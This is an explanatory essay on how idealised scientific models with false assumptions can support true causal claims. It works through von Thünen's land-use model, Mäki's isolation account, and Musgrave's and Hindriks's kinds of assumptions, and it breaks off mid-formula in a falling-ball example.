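# How models with false assumptions can support true claims about causes

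## What is an idealised model, and why is its falsehood a problem?

An idealised model is a simplified system that scientists describe using assumptions they know to be false, and study to learn about something real. Physicists work with frictionless planes, biologists with infinitely large populations, and economists with buyers who know every price. They use these models to draw conclusions about real slopes, species and markets. Many of these conclusions concern causes, such as why a population crashes or what makes rents rise. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what justifies drawing such conclusions from false assumptions.

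In *Models and the locus of their truth*, Uskali Mäki says he is chronically irritated by economists who answer criticism of their assumptions by saying that models are necessarily false, or that models are neither true nor false. Neither answer gives the critic a reason to believe the economist's conclusions.

### The parts of a model

Suppose someone drops a bunch of keys from a window ten metres above the pavement. In school physics, we calculate how long they take to land by imagining an object falling through empty space under a constant pull, which adds 9.8 metres per second to its speed every second. After *t* seconds the object has fallen ½ × 9.8 × *t*² metres, so it falls ten metres in √(20/9.8) seconds, or about 1.43.

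The imagined falling object is the **model**, a simplified system that people study in place of something else. A model may be imaginary, mathematical or physical. The real keys falling through the air of the street are the **target**. The words and the equation in the last paragraph are the **model description**. Mäki insists on separating the description from the model, since the same model can be described in prose, a diagram or algebra. This separation also clarifies what "false" means. The assumption that the space is empty is true of the model, because the modeller stipulated it. Critics who call the assumption false mean that it is false of the street.

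An **idealisation** is an assumption that deliberately misdescribes the target. The standard example is zero air resistance. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, distinguishes idealisations from errors, lies and hypotheses. Scientists withdraw an error or a hypothesis when they discover that it is false, but someone who assumes zero air resistance knows from the start that the assumption is false. Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Inexactness in Economic Theory*, adds that an idealisation exaggerates an actual property towards a limit, so that a small quantity becomes zero, a large one becomes infinite, or two nearly equal ones become exactly equal. He gives "Crocodiles have feathers" as an example of a falsehood that is not an idealisation.

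An **omission** leaves out a factor without any statement about it. The modeller never mentioned the colour of the keys or which door they open. Many philosophers call this abstraction, and Martin Jones describes it as "a matter of complete silence".

These definitions separate two complaints that critics of models often treat as one. Mäki uses the courtroom oath to describe them: models violate "the whole truth" because they leave so much out, and "nothing but the truth" because they contain assumptions that distort. The complaint about omission is weak on its own, because every description leaves things out. "The keys weigh ninety grams" is true even though it doesn't mention their colour. The complaint about falsehood is harder to dismiss, and adding detail does not answer it. A modeller could specify the exact shape of every key and still falsely assume that the keys fall through a vacuum.

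Omission and distortion are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Julia Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, gives the example of Marie Tharp, the oceanographer who mapped the Atlantic floor in the 1950s. Tharp left out the water, so she had to invent how the mountains beneath it would look. She shaded them as though the sun shone on them, and stretched their heights forty to one against their widths so that readers could see them. Sánchez-Dorado also cites the philosopher Collin Rice, who argues that leaving out one factor nearly always distorts others. For example, an account of development that leaves out the environment gets the contribution of the genes wrong.

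The example of the falling keys supports her point. A modeller who calculates with gravity alone and never mentions air writes down the same equation as one who states that air resistance is zero. The modeller can safely leave out the keys' colour because it makes no difference to the fall, but leaving out a cause that does make a difference has the same effect on the calculation as declaring it absent, and needs the same defence.

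### Three claims about a cause

The calculation comes with an explanation of why the keys fall. A **causal mechanism** consists of the parts and interactions through which a cause brings about its effect. Here the Earth attracts the keys, the attraction exerts a steady force, and the force speeds them up. Unlike the observation that released keys usually end up on the pavement, this explanation states what produces the fall, and so what would happen if the cause were different. For example, on the Moon, where the pull is about a sixth as strong, the same drop would take about three and a half seconds.

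"Gravity makes things fall" could still mean three things when someone drops a shop receipt from the same window and a gust carries it up over the roof. It might mean that gravity has a **tendency** to contribute a downward pull to the motion of anything with mass, even where other causes mask or outweigh the pull. It might mean that gravity is **operating** in this case, pulling on the receipt now, which is true even as the receipt rises. Or it might mean that gravity **settles the outcome**, so that anyone who knows about gravity knows where the receipt will end up, which is false in the gust.

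A cause can also have a tendency without operating. Nancy Cartwright, in *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'*, gives the example of aspirin, which has a relatively stable tendency to relieve headaches. An aspirin has this tendency even while it is still in its packet. Once swallowed, it may act against the headache and still not end it, because the headache was getting worse for other reasons.

Economists often express such claims with the phrase "other things being equal", and Hausman explains why many of them want something stronger. Read strictly, "other things being equal, a lower price raises demand" covers only cases where nothing else interferes, and in an economy something else nearly always does. A tendency claim also covers cases where something does interfere. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher who is the main source of this way of thinking, wrote that a moving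 body "tends to move in that manner even when counteracted". Hausman thinks the two readings differ less than they seem to, because a claim restricted to undisturbed cases can serve the same purpose if a separate rule for combining causes is added.

Confusing the three claims can lead to policies that fail. Cartwright gives the example of California, which copied a policy from Tennessee after well-conducted randomised trials there showed that smaller classes improved reading scores. California cut its class sizes almost in half, and scores hardly improved. On the widely accepted account, the state made the change in about a year, so it suddenly needed twice as many teachers and classrooms, and the quality of both dropped. If that is right, small classes kept their tendency to raise scores, and that tendency was operating even in California, where scores would have been lower still with poor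 teaching *and* large classes, but it did not determine the outcome. That the tendency was operating is a presumption, though. Nobody observed California with the hastily hired teachers and the old class sizes, and the claim that a masked cause is still operating usually depends on a comparison like this, which nobody can make directly.

### What follows from a false premise

A derivation is valid when its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are all true. Validity depends on how the steps connect, so a valid derivation with a false premise can have either a true or a false conclusion. For example, "all whales are fish" and "all fish live in water" together imply that all whales live in water. The first premise is false, but the conclusion is true. If the second premise is instead "all fish have gills", the derivation is still valid, but it leads to the false conclusion that all whales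 have gills.

The same is true of the model of the falling keys. Neither weight nor shape appears in the equation, so it also gives 1.43 seconds for the receipt. The keys land within a few hundredths of a second of that figure, but the receipt flutters about for several seconds. The same false assumption and the same arithmetic therefore give an answer that is nearly right for the keys and far too short for the receipt.

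So a critic cannot refute a model's conclusion by pointing out that an assumption is false. Arguing that the figure for the keys must be badly wrong because there is air in the street makes the same mistake as arguing that whales cannot live in water because they are not fish.

A modeller who uses a false premise also loses the guarantee that a valid derivation will lead to a true conclusion. Someone who relied on the argument above to conclude that whales live in water would be right by luck, since the reasons whales live in water have nothing to do with being fish. An accurate answer does not restore the guarantee. This matters a good deal for claims about causes, because a mistaken account of what produces a quantity can still give the correct figure for it.

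The modeller might avoid the trouble by never asserting the false premise. Roy Sorensen, a philosopher of logic and language, proposes something like this, and Juha Saatsi (2015) sets out the idea in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*. The modeller treats the idealisation as a supposition, as in a conditional proof, where one supposes P, derives Q from it, and concludes only that *if* P, then Q. Mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number in order to show that there is none, and they don't have to believe the supposition to do so. On this view, the modeller asserts only that if there were no air, the keys would land after 1.43 seconds, which is true.

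Saatsi objects that the proposal does not explain why idealised models succeed. He wants to know how a model that is false in one way can be successful in another, and he points out that the same question arises when scientists are simply mistaken about their subject. Whether they knew the assumption was false makes no difference to how well the model fits the world. His objection seems right. Sorensen's proposal clears the modeller of saying anything untrue, but the modeller's conclusion then applies only to a world without air, and not to the actual world, where the friend is standing on the pavement.

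### The missing premise

Researchers need a reason to apply a conclusion about a model to its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes learning from models as a two-stage process. Researchers first find out how the model behaves, then translate that knowledge into knowledge about the target. The translation takes work even when the model is a physical object. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through a tank cannot multiply the resistance they measure by 100 to get the ship's resistance, because the relation between the two is complicated and has to be studied separately.

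For a claim about a mechanism, the reasoning can be laid out in four lines.

1. In the model, where there is no air, gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the speed of the keys every second.
2. In the street there is air.
3. Gravity acts on the keys in the same way whether or not there is air.
4. So in the street, too, gravity contributes 9.8 metres per second, every second, to the motion of the keys.

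The conclusion does not follow without line 3, the premise that the mechanism works in the same way where the assumption fails. The argument needs this premise because the assumption is false. The premise cannot come from the model, because the model contains no air and so gives no information about how gravity acts in air.

Even with line 3, we can conclude only that gravity operates in the street and how much it contributes. Predicting the moment of landing also requires knowing what the air contributes and how the two contributions combine. The receipt therefore contradicts the prediction of 1.43 seconds but casts no doubt on the mechanism, because lines 1 to 4 hold for the receipt as well.

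In other subjects the counterpart of line 3 can easily be false. Hausman contrasts forces, each of which goes on making its own contribution when others are present, with the effect of pouring water over salt, which changes when other chemicals are in the mixture. Mill called causes of the first sort "mechanical". A calculation adapted from one of Hausman's shows why the difference matters. Suppose that each extra dollar on a product's price cuts its sales by 1,000 units if its rival's price stays the same, and that each extra dollar on the rival's price raises the product's sales by 200 units if the product's own price stays the same. The product's price then goes up by $5 and the rival's by $10. If the effects simply add, sales fall by 5,000 and rise by 2,000, a net loss of 3,000. But suppose that buyers are less put off by a price rise when the rival is expensive, so that each extra dollar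 on the product's price now cuts sales by only 600. The net loss is then 1,000. Both original statements were true under their own conditions, but adding the effects gives three times the actual loss because the rise in the rival's price changed the effect of the product's own price.

Cartwright makes the same point about policy trials. A well-run trial shows that a treatment worked somewhere, for some of the people in it. That result can help predict what will happen elsewhere if the treatment makes a stable contribution, but the trial does not show that the contribution is stable. The effect often depends on the whole local arrangement of causes and disappears without that arrangement.

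For gravity, the missing premise is justified by a well-tested theory that also covers the disturbing causes. In Cartwright's example, a magnet lifts a pin off a table, and physicists can say that the Earth is still pulling on the pin because they know how strongly the magnet pulls and can subtract that force. Hardly any models of markets, school systems or animal populations have such a good theory behind them. Mill simply asserted that economic causes combine as forces do, and Hausman sees no justification for this except that predictions made by combining the causes turn out to be correct. Where such predictions are scarce or wrong, a modeller needs some other good reason to think that a cause works in the world as it works in the model.

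## How can a model built on false assumptions contain a true claim?

In *Realistic realism about unrealistic models*, Mäki argues that many of the false assumptions in economics textbooks have a purpose. By assuming that other causes are absent or constant, a modeller can study one cause on its own, and then claim that the same cause is at work in the real world. Mäki calls this **isolation**. On his account, the claim about that cause can be true even though the assumptions about its surroundings are false.

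Mäki's favourite example is a model of farmland that Johann Heinrich von Thünen, a German landowner, published in 1826. Some call it the world's first economic model, and geographers still teach it. Mäki chose it because it looks so unlikely to contain a true claim. Its assumptions are false, and so is the pattern of farming that follows from them.

### A town on an empty plain

Von Thünen asked his readers to imagine a very large town in the middle of a fertile plain. The farmers on the plain take everything they produce to the town by oxcart and sell it there. He then asked what farmers at different distances from the town would grow.

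Mäki lists sixteen assumptions behind this picture. The main ones appear below, with the cause that each shuts out.

| False assumption | What it shuts out |
|---|---|
| The plain has no mountains or valleys | Terrain |
| No navigable river or canal crosses it | Cheap carriage by water |
| The soil is equally fertile everywhere | Differences in soil |
| The climate is the same everywhere | Differences in weather |
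| Wilderness cuts the plain off from the rest of the world | Outside trade |
| There is no other town | Rival markets |
| Transport costs rise in strict proportion to distance | Roads, railways and ways of preserving food |
| Prices are fixed | Shortages and gluts |
| Producing a crop costs the same everywhere | Local differences in wages and materials |
| Farmers have all the relevant information | Ignorance, and the search for information |
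| Farmers always maximise their income | Habit and sentiment |

With all of this excluded, fields differ only in their distance from the town. A few of the sixteen assumptions serve a different purpose. For example, von Thünen treats the town as a single point, which gives every farm one definite distance from it.

### How distance sorts the crops

The rent of a hectare is what remains from a year's produce once the farmer has paid to grow it and haul it to town:

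rent = yield × (price − production cost − freight rate × distance)

The yield is in tonnes per hectare, and the price and costs are per tonne. Farmers compete for land, so a farmer who tried to keep part of this sum would lose the field to a neighbour who offered the landowner more. Each field is therefore used for the product that leaves the most rent.

Suppose that haulage costs $5 per tonne per kilometre, and that farmers choose among three products. The figures are invented.

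| Product | Tonnes per hectare | Price less production cost, per tonne | Rent per hectare at *m* kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 10 | $60 | 600 − 50*m* |
| Grain | 2 | $150 | 300 − 10*m* |
| Ranching | 0.4 | $300 | 120 − 2*m* |

A hectare of vegetables yields ten tonnes for market, so each extra kilometre lowers its rent by $50. A hectare of ranchland yields less than half a tonne, so its rent falls by only $2 per kilometre. Five kilometres from the town, vegetables leave $350 per hectare, grain $250 and ranching $110, so farmers grow vegetables. At fifteen kilometres, hauling the vegetables would cost more than they earn, while grain still leaves $150 and ranching $90.

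The boundary between two products lies where their rents are equal. For vegetables and grain, 600 − 50*m* = 300 − 10*m*, which gives *m* = 7.5. For grain and ranching, 300 − 10*m* = 120 − 2*m*, which gives *m* = 22.5. The rent from ranching reaches zero at 60 kilometres, and beyond that nobody farms. Because each product's rent depends only on distance from the town, each boundary is a circle, and the plain divides into rings.

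Von Thünen's own model had more rings than this. He put milk, fruit and vegetables near the town because they spoil, and firewood and timber because they are heavy for their value. Grain came further out, and livestock furthest of all, since animals can walk to market.

Mäki calls the process that produces the rings the "Thünen mechanism". Land nearer the town has higher rent but lower transport costs. Farmers compete for land and want the highest net income, so they settle where the balance of rent and transport costs suits their product.

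### A canal and a better harvest

Nobody has seen farmland arranged in perfect rings, and von Thünen did not expect to. He drew a second version of his map with a navigable river and a smaller town, and the same calculation shows the effects of such changes.

Suppose a canal runs out from the town and halves the freight rate for farms along its banks. The three rents there become 600 − 25*m*, 300 − 5*m* and 120 − *m*. The boundary between vegetables and grain moves from 7.5 to 15 kilometres, and the boundary between grain and ranching from 22.5 to 45. The circles stretch into long strips along the canal, so ten kilometres from town, land beside the canal now grows vegetables while land away from it still grows grain.

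If there is no canal, but a new variety of grain doubles the yield at the same production cost per tonne, the rent from grain becomes 600 − 20*m*. Vegetables still give 600 − 50*m*, which equals the rent from grain at the town's edge and is lower everywhere else. The vegetable ring disappears, and grain grows from the town out to nearly 27 kilometres.

This result depends on the assumption that prices are fixed. In a real town with no vegetables for sale, their price would rise until someone nearby planted them again. But in the model, anyone who predicted that vegetables would be grown around the town would be wrong.

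Distance lowers rent in all three versions. After the new grain arrives, each extra kilometre takes $20 off the rent of a hectare of grain, twice as much as before, because there is twice as much grain to haul. As with gravity and the shop receipt, the tendency of distance to lower rent still operates, but it does not settle which crop grows where. Finding wheat at the gates of a town would refute the claim that vegetables always grow nearest, but not the claim that distance tends to lower rent.

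That claim could still be false. If a government railway charged the same for a tonne of grain however far it travelled, distance would not lower the rent of land along the line. Distance would also have no effect on rent where custom fixed all rents, because farmers who paid less for haulage would keep the savings.

The three calculations cannot rule out such cases. Each contains the term "freight rate × distance", so distance was bound to lower rent. We have reason to believe the claim about real farmland because carriers usually charge more for longer journeys and landowners usually accept the higher offer. Someone has to check these facts. They play the same role here as the missing premise about gravity, that the cause works in the same way where the assumptions fail.

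The pattern offers weaker support. Mäki notes that real farmland often falls into rough zones, but adds that other causes can erase even these if they are strong enough.

### Isolation on paper and in the laboratory

Experimenters also isolate causes. An agronomist testing a fertiliser might grow two plots from the same seed, in the same soil and under the same roof, and treat only one. Von Thünen wanted to isolate the effect of distance, so he assumed that the soil was uniform. Mäki sums up the similarity as "models are experiments and experiments are models". Models and experiments both leave open whether the result holds elsewhere, as California's experience with small classes showed for an experiment.

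A modeller has better control over outside influences than an experimenter. The agronomist's roof may leak, or one plot may get more sun, but von Thünen's plain contains only what he put there.

The agronomist, however, uses real fertiliser, which may kill the plants whatever she expected. In von Thünen's model, distance can have only the effects that his assumptions give it. He could discover from the model that freight costs and competition for land together produce rings, which is not obvious until someone works it out, but not that carriers charge by distance. Grüne-Yanoff, a philosopher who has criticised the isolation account, quotes Mäki as conceding that theoretical isolation imitates only "a limited portion of the logical structure" of an experiment.

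The comparison with experiments also helps Mäki answer an objection from the economist Robert Sugden. Sugden thinks of isolation as removing features from a real thing one by one. He points out that modellers often add features that no real thing has instead. The assumption of perfect information, for instance, seems to give farmers superhuman minds.

Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, replies that this assumption removes something, the process of finding things out. He also compares making the assumption to purifying a substance by adding a cleaning agent, as a chemist might. On his view, a modeller can isolate a cause by adding or removing things, as long as the other causes make no difference in the resulting system. This makes isolation a rather broad notion, and *Isolation Is Not Characteristic of Models* (2011) rejects it, arguing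 that most modellers never start with a concrete environment and then bring it under control.

### What makes the plain a model of farmland

Mäki shows that resemblance is not enough to make one thing represent another. A pebble dropped into a pond makes rings that look much more like the rings in von Thünen's model than any real farmland does. The model still doesn't represent ponds, because von Thünen was writing about farmland and the rings in a pond have different causes from those in his model.

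On his account, a model represents a target only when someone uses it to stand for that target, for some purpose and audience, and supplies a commentary that connects these elements. In this **model commentary**, the modeller explains the model's purpose and which of its parts are meant to be true of the target.

In this case the agent is von Thünen, the model is his imaginary state, and the target is the use of real agricultural land. His purpose was to find out what distance contributes to land use, and his audience was the reader. In his commentary, he asked the reader not to dismiss the imaginary assumptions as arbitrary, explaining that he needed them to establish how a factor works that "we see but dimly in reality", where it is always in conflict with others. Later in the book he added that the principle that shaped the isolated state "is also present in reality", though other conditions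 change its form.

The commentary matters because the model itself doesn't show which of its parts are supposed to be true. "There are no rivers" and "haulage costs more over longer distances" are both features of the imaginary plain. Readers know that von Thünen meant only the second to be true of the real world because he told them what he was trying to establish.

Mäki requires that a model could resemble its target in the respects that matter to its user, but not that it actually does. If real carriers all charged a flat rate, von Thünen would still have represented farmland, but he would have been wrong about it.

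He therefore distinguishes two ways of using a model. People study a **surrogate** to learn about the target, whereas they study a **substitute** only out of interest in the model itself. The same model can be either. A student who practises drawing rent curves for an examination is using von Thünen's plain as a substitute. A planner who wants to know how a new railway will affect land prices is using it as a surrogate and so, unlike the student, has to consider whether carriers charge by distance.

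### Where the truth lies

Ronald Giere recounts in *Models of Experiments* that philosophers of science used to study how a theory relates to an observation, and thought of both as sentences or something like them. They have increasingly turned to how theoretical models relate to models of data. This raises a new question, because it is not clear that a model can be true or false in the way a sentence can.

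According to Mäki, Giere holds that a model cannot contain a true claim. A model is an abstract object, not a piece of language, so it is no more true or false than a triangle. The sentences that describe the model are true of it, but only trivially, because they define it. Giere uses the term "theoretical hypothesis" for a separate claim that a real system is similar to the model in certain respects and to a certain degree. This claim can be true or false in a nontrivial way. For example, someone might claim that rents around Hamburg fall with distance as they do in the isolated state, to within ten per cent.

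Mäki looks for truth in the model's mechanism, because its assumptions are false of the world and its rings match real farmland poorly or not at all. In the isolated state, distance affects land use through freight costs and rents. If the same process operates in the real world, that part of the model is true. Mäki rejects the idea that a model is true if it is useful or persuasive, because false models can be both.

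A truth of this kind is partial, because distance is only one of the causes that shape land use. Mäki distinguishes partial truth from approximate truth. The claim that distance lowers rent covers only one cause, but may describe it exactly. If vegetable growing really stops at 8 kilometres, the claim that it stops at 7.5 is an approximately true description of the outcome.

The part of the model that he wants to call true still contains an idealisation, which complicates his solution. Its mechanism includes farmers who maximise their income, and real farmers do not quite do that. The claim can be weakened to say that distance will lower rents if enough farmers bid roughly what a field is worth to them. But the model does not contain this weaker claim, so somebody has to state it separately, as Giere says they should.

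For von Thünen's model, it makes very little difference whether Giere or Mäki is right. Giere would ask whether the hypothesis that distance works on real land as it does in the isolated state is true, while Mäki would ask whether the mechanism in the isolated state also operates on real land. The same evidence about carriers and landowners would settle both questions. Mäki even suggests a compromise, which is to write out the content of the mechanism as a sentence and treat that sentence as what is true or false.

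The dispute matters more for how critics can hold modellers to account. An economist who says that models are neither true nor false agrees with Giere, but critics can still challenge her. On Giere's view, she says something about the world only if she offers a hypothesis that is true or false.

Mäki's view has a different weakness. He suggests that we may call a whole model true if the only part its author presents as true is true. An author could then keep a model true by withdrawing each part that fails. For example, if von Thünen had predicted vegetables around Rostock and found wheat, he could have said that he meant only the tendency.

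Mäki knows that commentaries shift with their audience. He suspects that the economist Thomas Schelling played down what his models of segregated cities were for, to give critics less to attack. Giere's way of speaking seems safer because it requires someone to write the claim down. On either view, readers should judge a model by what its author claimed for it before the evidence came in.

### Despite the false assumptions, or thanks to them?

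Mäki argues that a model may be true despite its false assumptions. He also defends the stronger thesis that a model's false assumptions may help us reach a truth.

The weaker thesis holds for von Thünen's model. The claim that distance lowers rent does not require uniform soil or a plain without canals, and it remained true when the freight rate and the yield changed. Mäki uses this thesis against the popular view that a modeller can approach the truth only by replacing the false assumptions one at a time, adding rivers, then varied soils, then other towns. He accepts that predicting the actual map requires this, because rivers and differences in soil matter far too much to ignore. But someone who only wants to know what distance contributes can stop at the simple model.

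Cartwright appears to disagree. As Mäki reads her, she mostly treats the idealisations as conditions on where a model applies, so it can be true only in places that meet them. Since no real plain meets von Thünen's conditions, his model would be true nowhere. Much of the disagreement depends on which claim the model is supposed to support. Cartwright is right that the rings appear only under those conditions, but Mäki is right about the effect of distance, provided that freight and rents work outside the model as they do inside it.

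For a harder test of the stronger thesis, suppose that the soil improves with distance from the town, so that a hectare yields two tonnes of grain beside the walls, three tonnes at ten kilometres and four at fifteen. The rent from grain is then 2 × 150 = $300 at the town, 3 × (150 − 50) = $300 at ten kilometres, and 4 × (150 − 75) = $300 at fifteen. Haulage costs the farmer at fifteen kilometres $300 per hectare, but the better soil exactly makes up for it, so a surveyor who recorded only the rents would conclude that distance makes no difference. If we assume that the soil is uniform, the effect of distance appears at once. This is what von Thünen meant when he said that we see the factor only dimly in reality, and in this sense we do learn about distance thanks to a false assumption.

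Von Thünen's assumption that soil is uniform helps because it holds the soil constant, not because it is false. It is false only because real soil varies. If he had found a plain where the soil really was uniform, the assumption would have been true and would have worked just as well.

We can also reach the same conclusion without false assumptions. If two equally fertile fields grow the same crop and one is a kilometre further from the town, the rent formula implies that the further field earns less, by the yield multiplied by the freight rate, whatever the soil is like elsewhere. So the imaginary assumptions aren't needed to show the effect of distance on rent, though von Thünen called them "a necessary part" of his argument. They are more useful for showing how several crops with different freight costs form zones, which would be very hard to see on a map where soil, rivers and rival towns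 all varied.

So the stronger thesis is right if it means that false assumptions can make a cause easier to find and understand, but the truth about the cause does not depend on them. Even then, the thesis holds only where a cause can be separated from its surroundings without changing how it works. Mäki accepts this limit. In his example, biologists who consistently left the heart or the brain out of their theory of the human body would not have isolated the other organs, because those organs do not work without a heart or a brain.

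## What true claim can stand behind a false assumption?

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman published a famous defence of false assumptions. Researchers had concluded that business firms do not try to maximise their profits, as many economic models assume, and critics took this as evidence against the models. Friedman replied that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand. He thought that comparing the assumptions with the facts added nothing to that test. He gave the example of leaves, which grow roughly where they would if each leaf were trying to catch as much sunlight as possible. Leaves don't try to do anything, but this assumption correctly predicts that they grow more densely on the sunny side of a tree.

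Friedman went further and held that important theories need false assumptions, because a theory is important when it explains a lot with a little. In his words, "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". But he added that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a significant theory.

This defence is little help with claims about causes, because accurate predictions are not enough to support them. It is also incomplete for new cases, because good predictions last year are a reason to use a model this year only if the factors it ignores still matter as little as they did then, which is a claim about the world that may be false.

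Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, argued that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption, which Musgrave called negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions. Suppose an economist writes "the government has a balanced budget". This is a negligibility assumption if she means that any surplus or deficit has a negligible effect on what she is studying. It is a domain assumption if she means that her theory covers only governments that balance their budgets. It is a heuristic assumption if she is starting with the simple case to make the theory easier to develop. Musgrave argued that Friedman's dictum is false of all three. It is false of domain assumptions because a theory that covers only governments unlike any real one does not apply to real governments.

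### Four claims about a closed economy

Mäki (2000) revised Musgrave's list in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*. He developed it further with the example "the economy is closed", which means that a country has no imports or exports. Macroeconomists often assume this, though it is seldom exactly true. In *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, Mäki proposes that we ask what the modeller is prepared to assert about the real world, or about her own work, when she uses the sentence, rather than treat it as a claim about a real country, and the answer has to come from the model commentary.

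| Kind of claim | The claim in full | What would make it true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Foreign trade affects the outcome too little to matter for this purpose | The effect of trade is smaller than the error that the user can accept | Estimate the effect and compare it with that error |
| Applicability | The model applies only to economies with no foreign trade, or with so little that its effects are negligible | The model suits those economies and no others | Compare its results in economies with little trade and in economies with a lot |
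| Early-step | Early versions of the model leave out trade, and later versions include it | Modellers do build the later versions | Look at the later chapters or papers, or wait for them |
| Tractability | Leaving out trade makes the problem easier to solve | The problem is harder, or insoluble, with trade included | Try to solve it with trade included |

Whether a **negligibility assumption** is true depends partly on what the model is for. Suppose a central bank wants to forecast inflation to within half a percentage point, and foreign trade moves inflation by 0.2 points in the United States and 2 points in Finland. These figures are invented, but Mäki uses the same two countries because the American economy depends less on trade. The claim that trade is negligible is then true for the United States but false for Finland. If the bank needed a forecast accurate to within 0.1 points, the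 claim would be false for both countries.

Mäki points out that we can write the purpose into the claim. "Trade moves American inflation by less than half a point" is true or false regardless of who uses it or why. This seems the better practice, because the modeller must then say how much error she can accept before anyone measures the error.

A model usually leaves out many factors, so the modeller has to consider their combined effect. Mäki's list, published in 2000, includes a "joint negligibility assumption", which says that this combined effect is negligible. Ten influences of 0.1 points each could shift inflation by a whole point if they all pushed the same way, while two large influences could cancel out.

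Mäki also calls a factor negligible when it is irrelevant to the mechanism a modeller wants to explain, even if it matters for prediction. A lecturer might use a closed economy to explain how government spending creates jobs, setting trade aside even when discussing an open economy such as Finland. This is risky because people in an open economy spend part of any extra income on imports, so trade changes how many jobs the government spending creates at home. The lecturer needs a reason to think that the mechanism works in much the same way when trade is present.

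Modellers often turn to an **applicability assumption** after they discover that a factor is not negligible everywhere. In Mäki's example, a model that ignores people's sense of fairness may do well for some markets but is likely to fail in labour markets, so the modeller restricts it to the others. This justifies using the model only where the condition holds, and someone has to check that it does. Mäki observes that economists seldom state such restrictions explicitly or test them systematically, and mostly rely on judgement.

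An **early-step assumption** is easy to verify when the later step has already happened. For example, many textbooks begin with a closed economy and open it some chapters later. If the later model does not exist yet, the modeller may be predicting that someone will build it, and that prediction may be true or false. She may also only be promising or hoping, and Mäki notes that promises and hopes are not straightforwardly true or false.

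Claims of negligibility and applicability can justify an assumption because their truth depends partly on the target. If trade has little effect on American inflation, that is a reason to apply the closed model's conclusion about inflation to the United States. The truth of early-step and tractability claims depends only on what modellers do and find easy. An economist studying Singapore, where trade dominates the economy, could truthfully say that leaving out trade simplifies the algebra and that she will include it in her next paper, but neither statement is a reason to believe her present results about Singapore.

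Mäki adds similar but less respectable claims, such as that a closed economy makes for a beautiful model, or that a certain journal will not accept a paper that doesn't assume one. Both might be true, but nobody would think they supported a forecast. He allows that facts about modelling practice can contribute to a justification when we look at how a whole research community's models develop. Even then, the support comes from what the later models show about the effect of trade.

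### Assumptions made to get an answer

The term **tractability assumption** comes from Hindriks's *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions* (2005). His main example is a method of measuring productivity growth that the economist Robert Solow published in 1957. Solow defined productivity growth as the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and extra capital. Labour's contribution is the growth in labour multiplied by labour's share of costs. Calculating that share requires the marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), which statistical offices do not normally record.

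Solow therefore assumed perfect competition. Under perfect competition price equals marginal cost, so he could use shares of income instead of shares of costs. Without an assumption like this, he would have had one equation with two unknowns. He also assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both labour and capital doubles output. The two shares then add up to one, so he needed data only on capital's share and could get labour's by subtraction. Hindriks doubts that Solow believed competition was perfect, since Solow described having to assume competitive markets for labour and capital as a drawback of his method.

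Solow's method can mismeasure productivity growth when firms charge more than marginal cost. Suppose they charge 25 per cent more, so that labour makes up 75 per cent of costs but receives only 60 per cent of income. The other 40 per cent, which includes the firms' extra profit, goes to the owners of capital. In a boom, hours worked rise by 4 per cent and output by 3 per cent, while the stock of capital stays the same. The extra labour contributes 0.75 × 4 = 3 per cent, which accounts for all of the growth, so productivity has not changed. Solow's method takes labour's share to be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so it attributes only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 per cent to labour and counts the remaining 0.6 per cent as productivity growth. If hours and output then fall by the same percentages in a slump, the method gives a 0.6 per cent fall in productivity.

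Economists who used the method on American data found that productivity rose in booms and fell in recessions. In the 1980s Robert Hall dropped the assumption of perfect competition and argued that the assumption was responsible for at least part of this pattern. The tractability claim was still true, because the assumption made productivity measurable, but economists could not tell from that how good the measurements were.

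In *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, Hindriks (2006) separates an assumption, such as "competition is perfect", from a second-order assumption about why the modeller makes it. Musgrave's point then becomes that the second-order assumption should be true even if the first is false. But a true second-order assumption cannot be enough, since "I assume perfect competition because I cannot solve the equation otherwise" was true in Solow's case. Hindriks likewise argues that anyone who wants theories to describe the world truly will want to relax tractability assumptions, because they are not even approximately true.

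Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), also ties tractability to later correction. He describes theorists who simplify a problem so that they can compute an answer, expecting to remove the simplification as computers and mathematics improve. Mäki objects that tractability and later correction are separate. A modeller has reason to drop an assumption if the factor it leaves out turns out to matter, but not merely because the assumption makes a problem easier. If the factor turns out not to matter, she can keep the assumption permanently, as both a tractability assumption and a negligibility assumption. Modellers also make temporary assumptions for other reasons, as when a textbook author starts with a closed economy because students find it easier to learn.

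Mäki's objection seems right, and it also applies to a more permissive view. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, the philosopher Ernan McMullin accepted idealisations made for ease of calculation as long as scientists could, at least in principle, replace them as science progressed. But we can know that a correction is possible without knowing how large it would be. Making the correction would show its size, though a less complete check is often enough. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that philosophers have come to hold too idealised a picture of how scientists replace false assumptions, and that physicists have several looser ways of checking them.

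### A heavy ball and a light one

To defend his view, Friedman pointed out that the formula for a fall in a vacuum works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof but very badly for a feather, although the air pressure is the same for both. Mäki reads this as an argument about negligibility and applicability, though Friedman did not use those terms.

Someone drops a solid steel ball and a table-tennis ball from a height of 20 metres. Without air, each would land after √(2 × 20/9.8) = 2.02 seconds. In air, the resistance on a ball grows roughly with the square of its speed until it equals the ball's weight, and from then on the ball falls at a constant **terminal speed**. This is about 80 metres per second for the steel ball and about 9 for the table-tennis ball. If *V* is the terminal speed and *v* the present speed, the ball accelerates at 9.8 × (1 − *v*²/*V*²) metres per second per second.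 Working out the time for a fall of *h* metres from rest gives

*t* = (*V*/*g*) × arcosh(e^(*gh*/*V*²))

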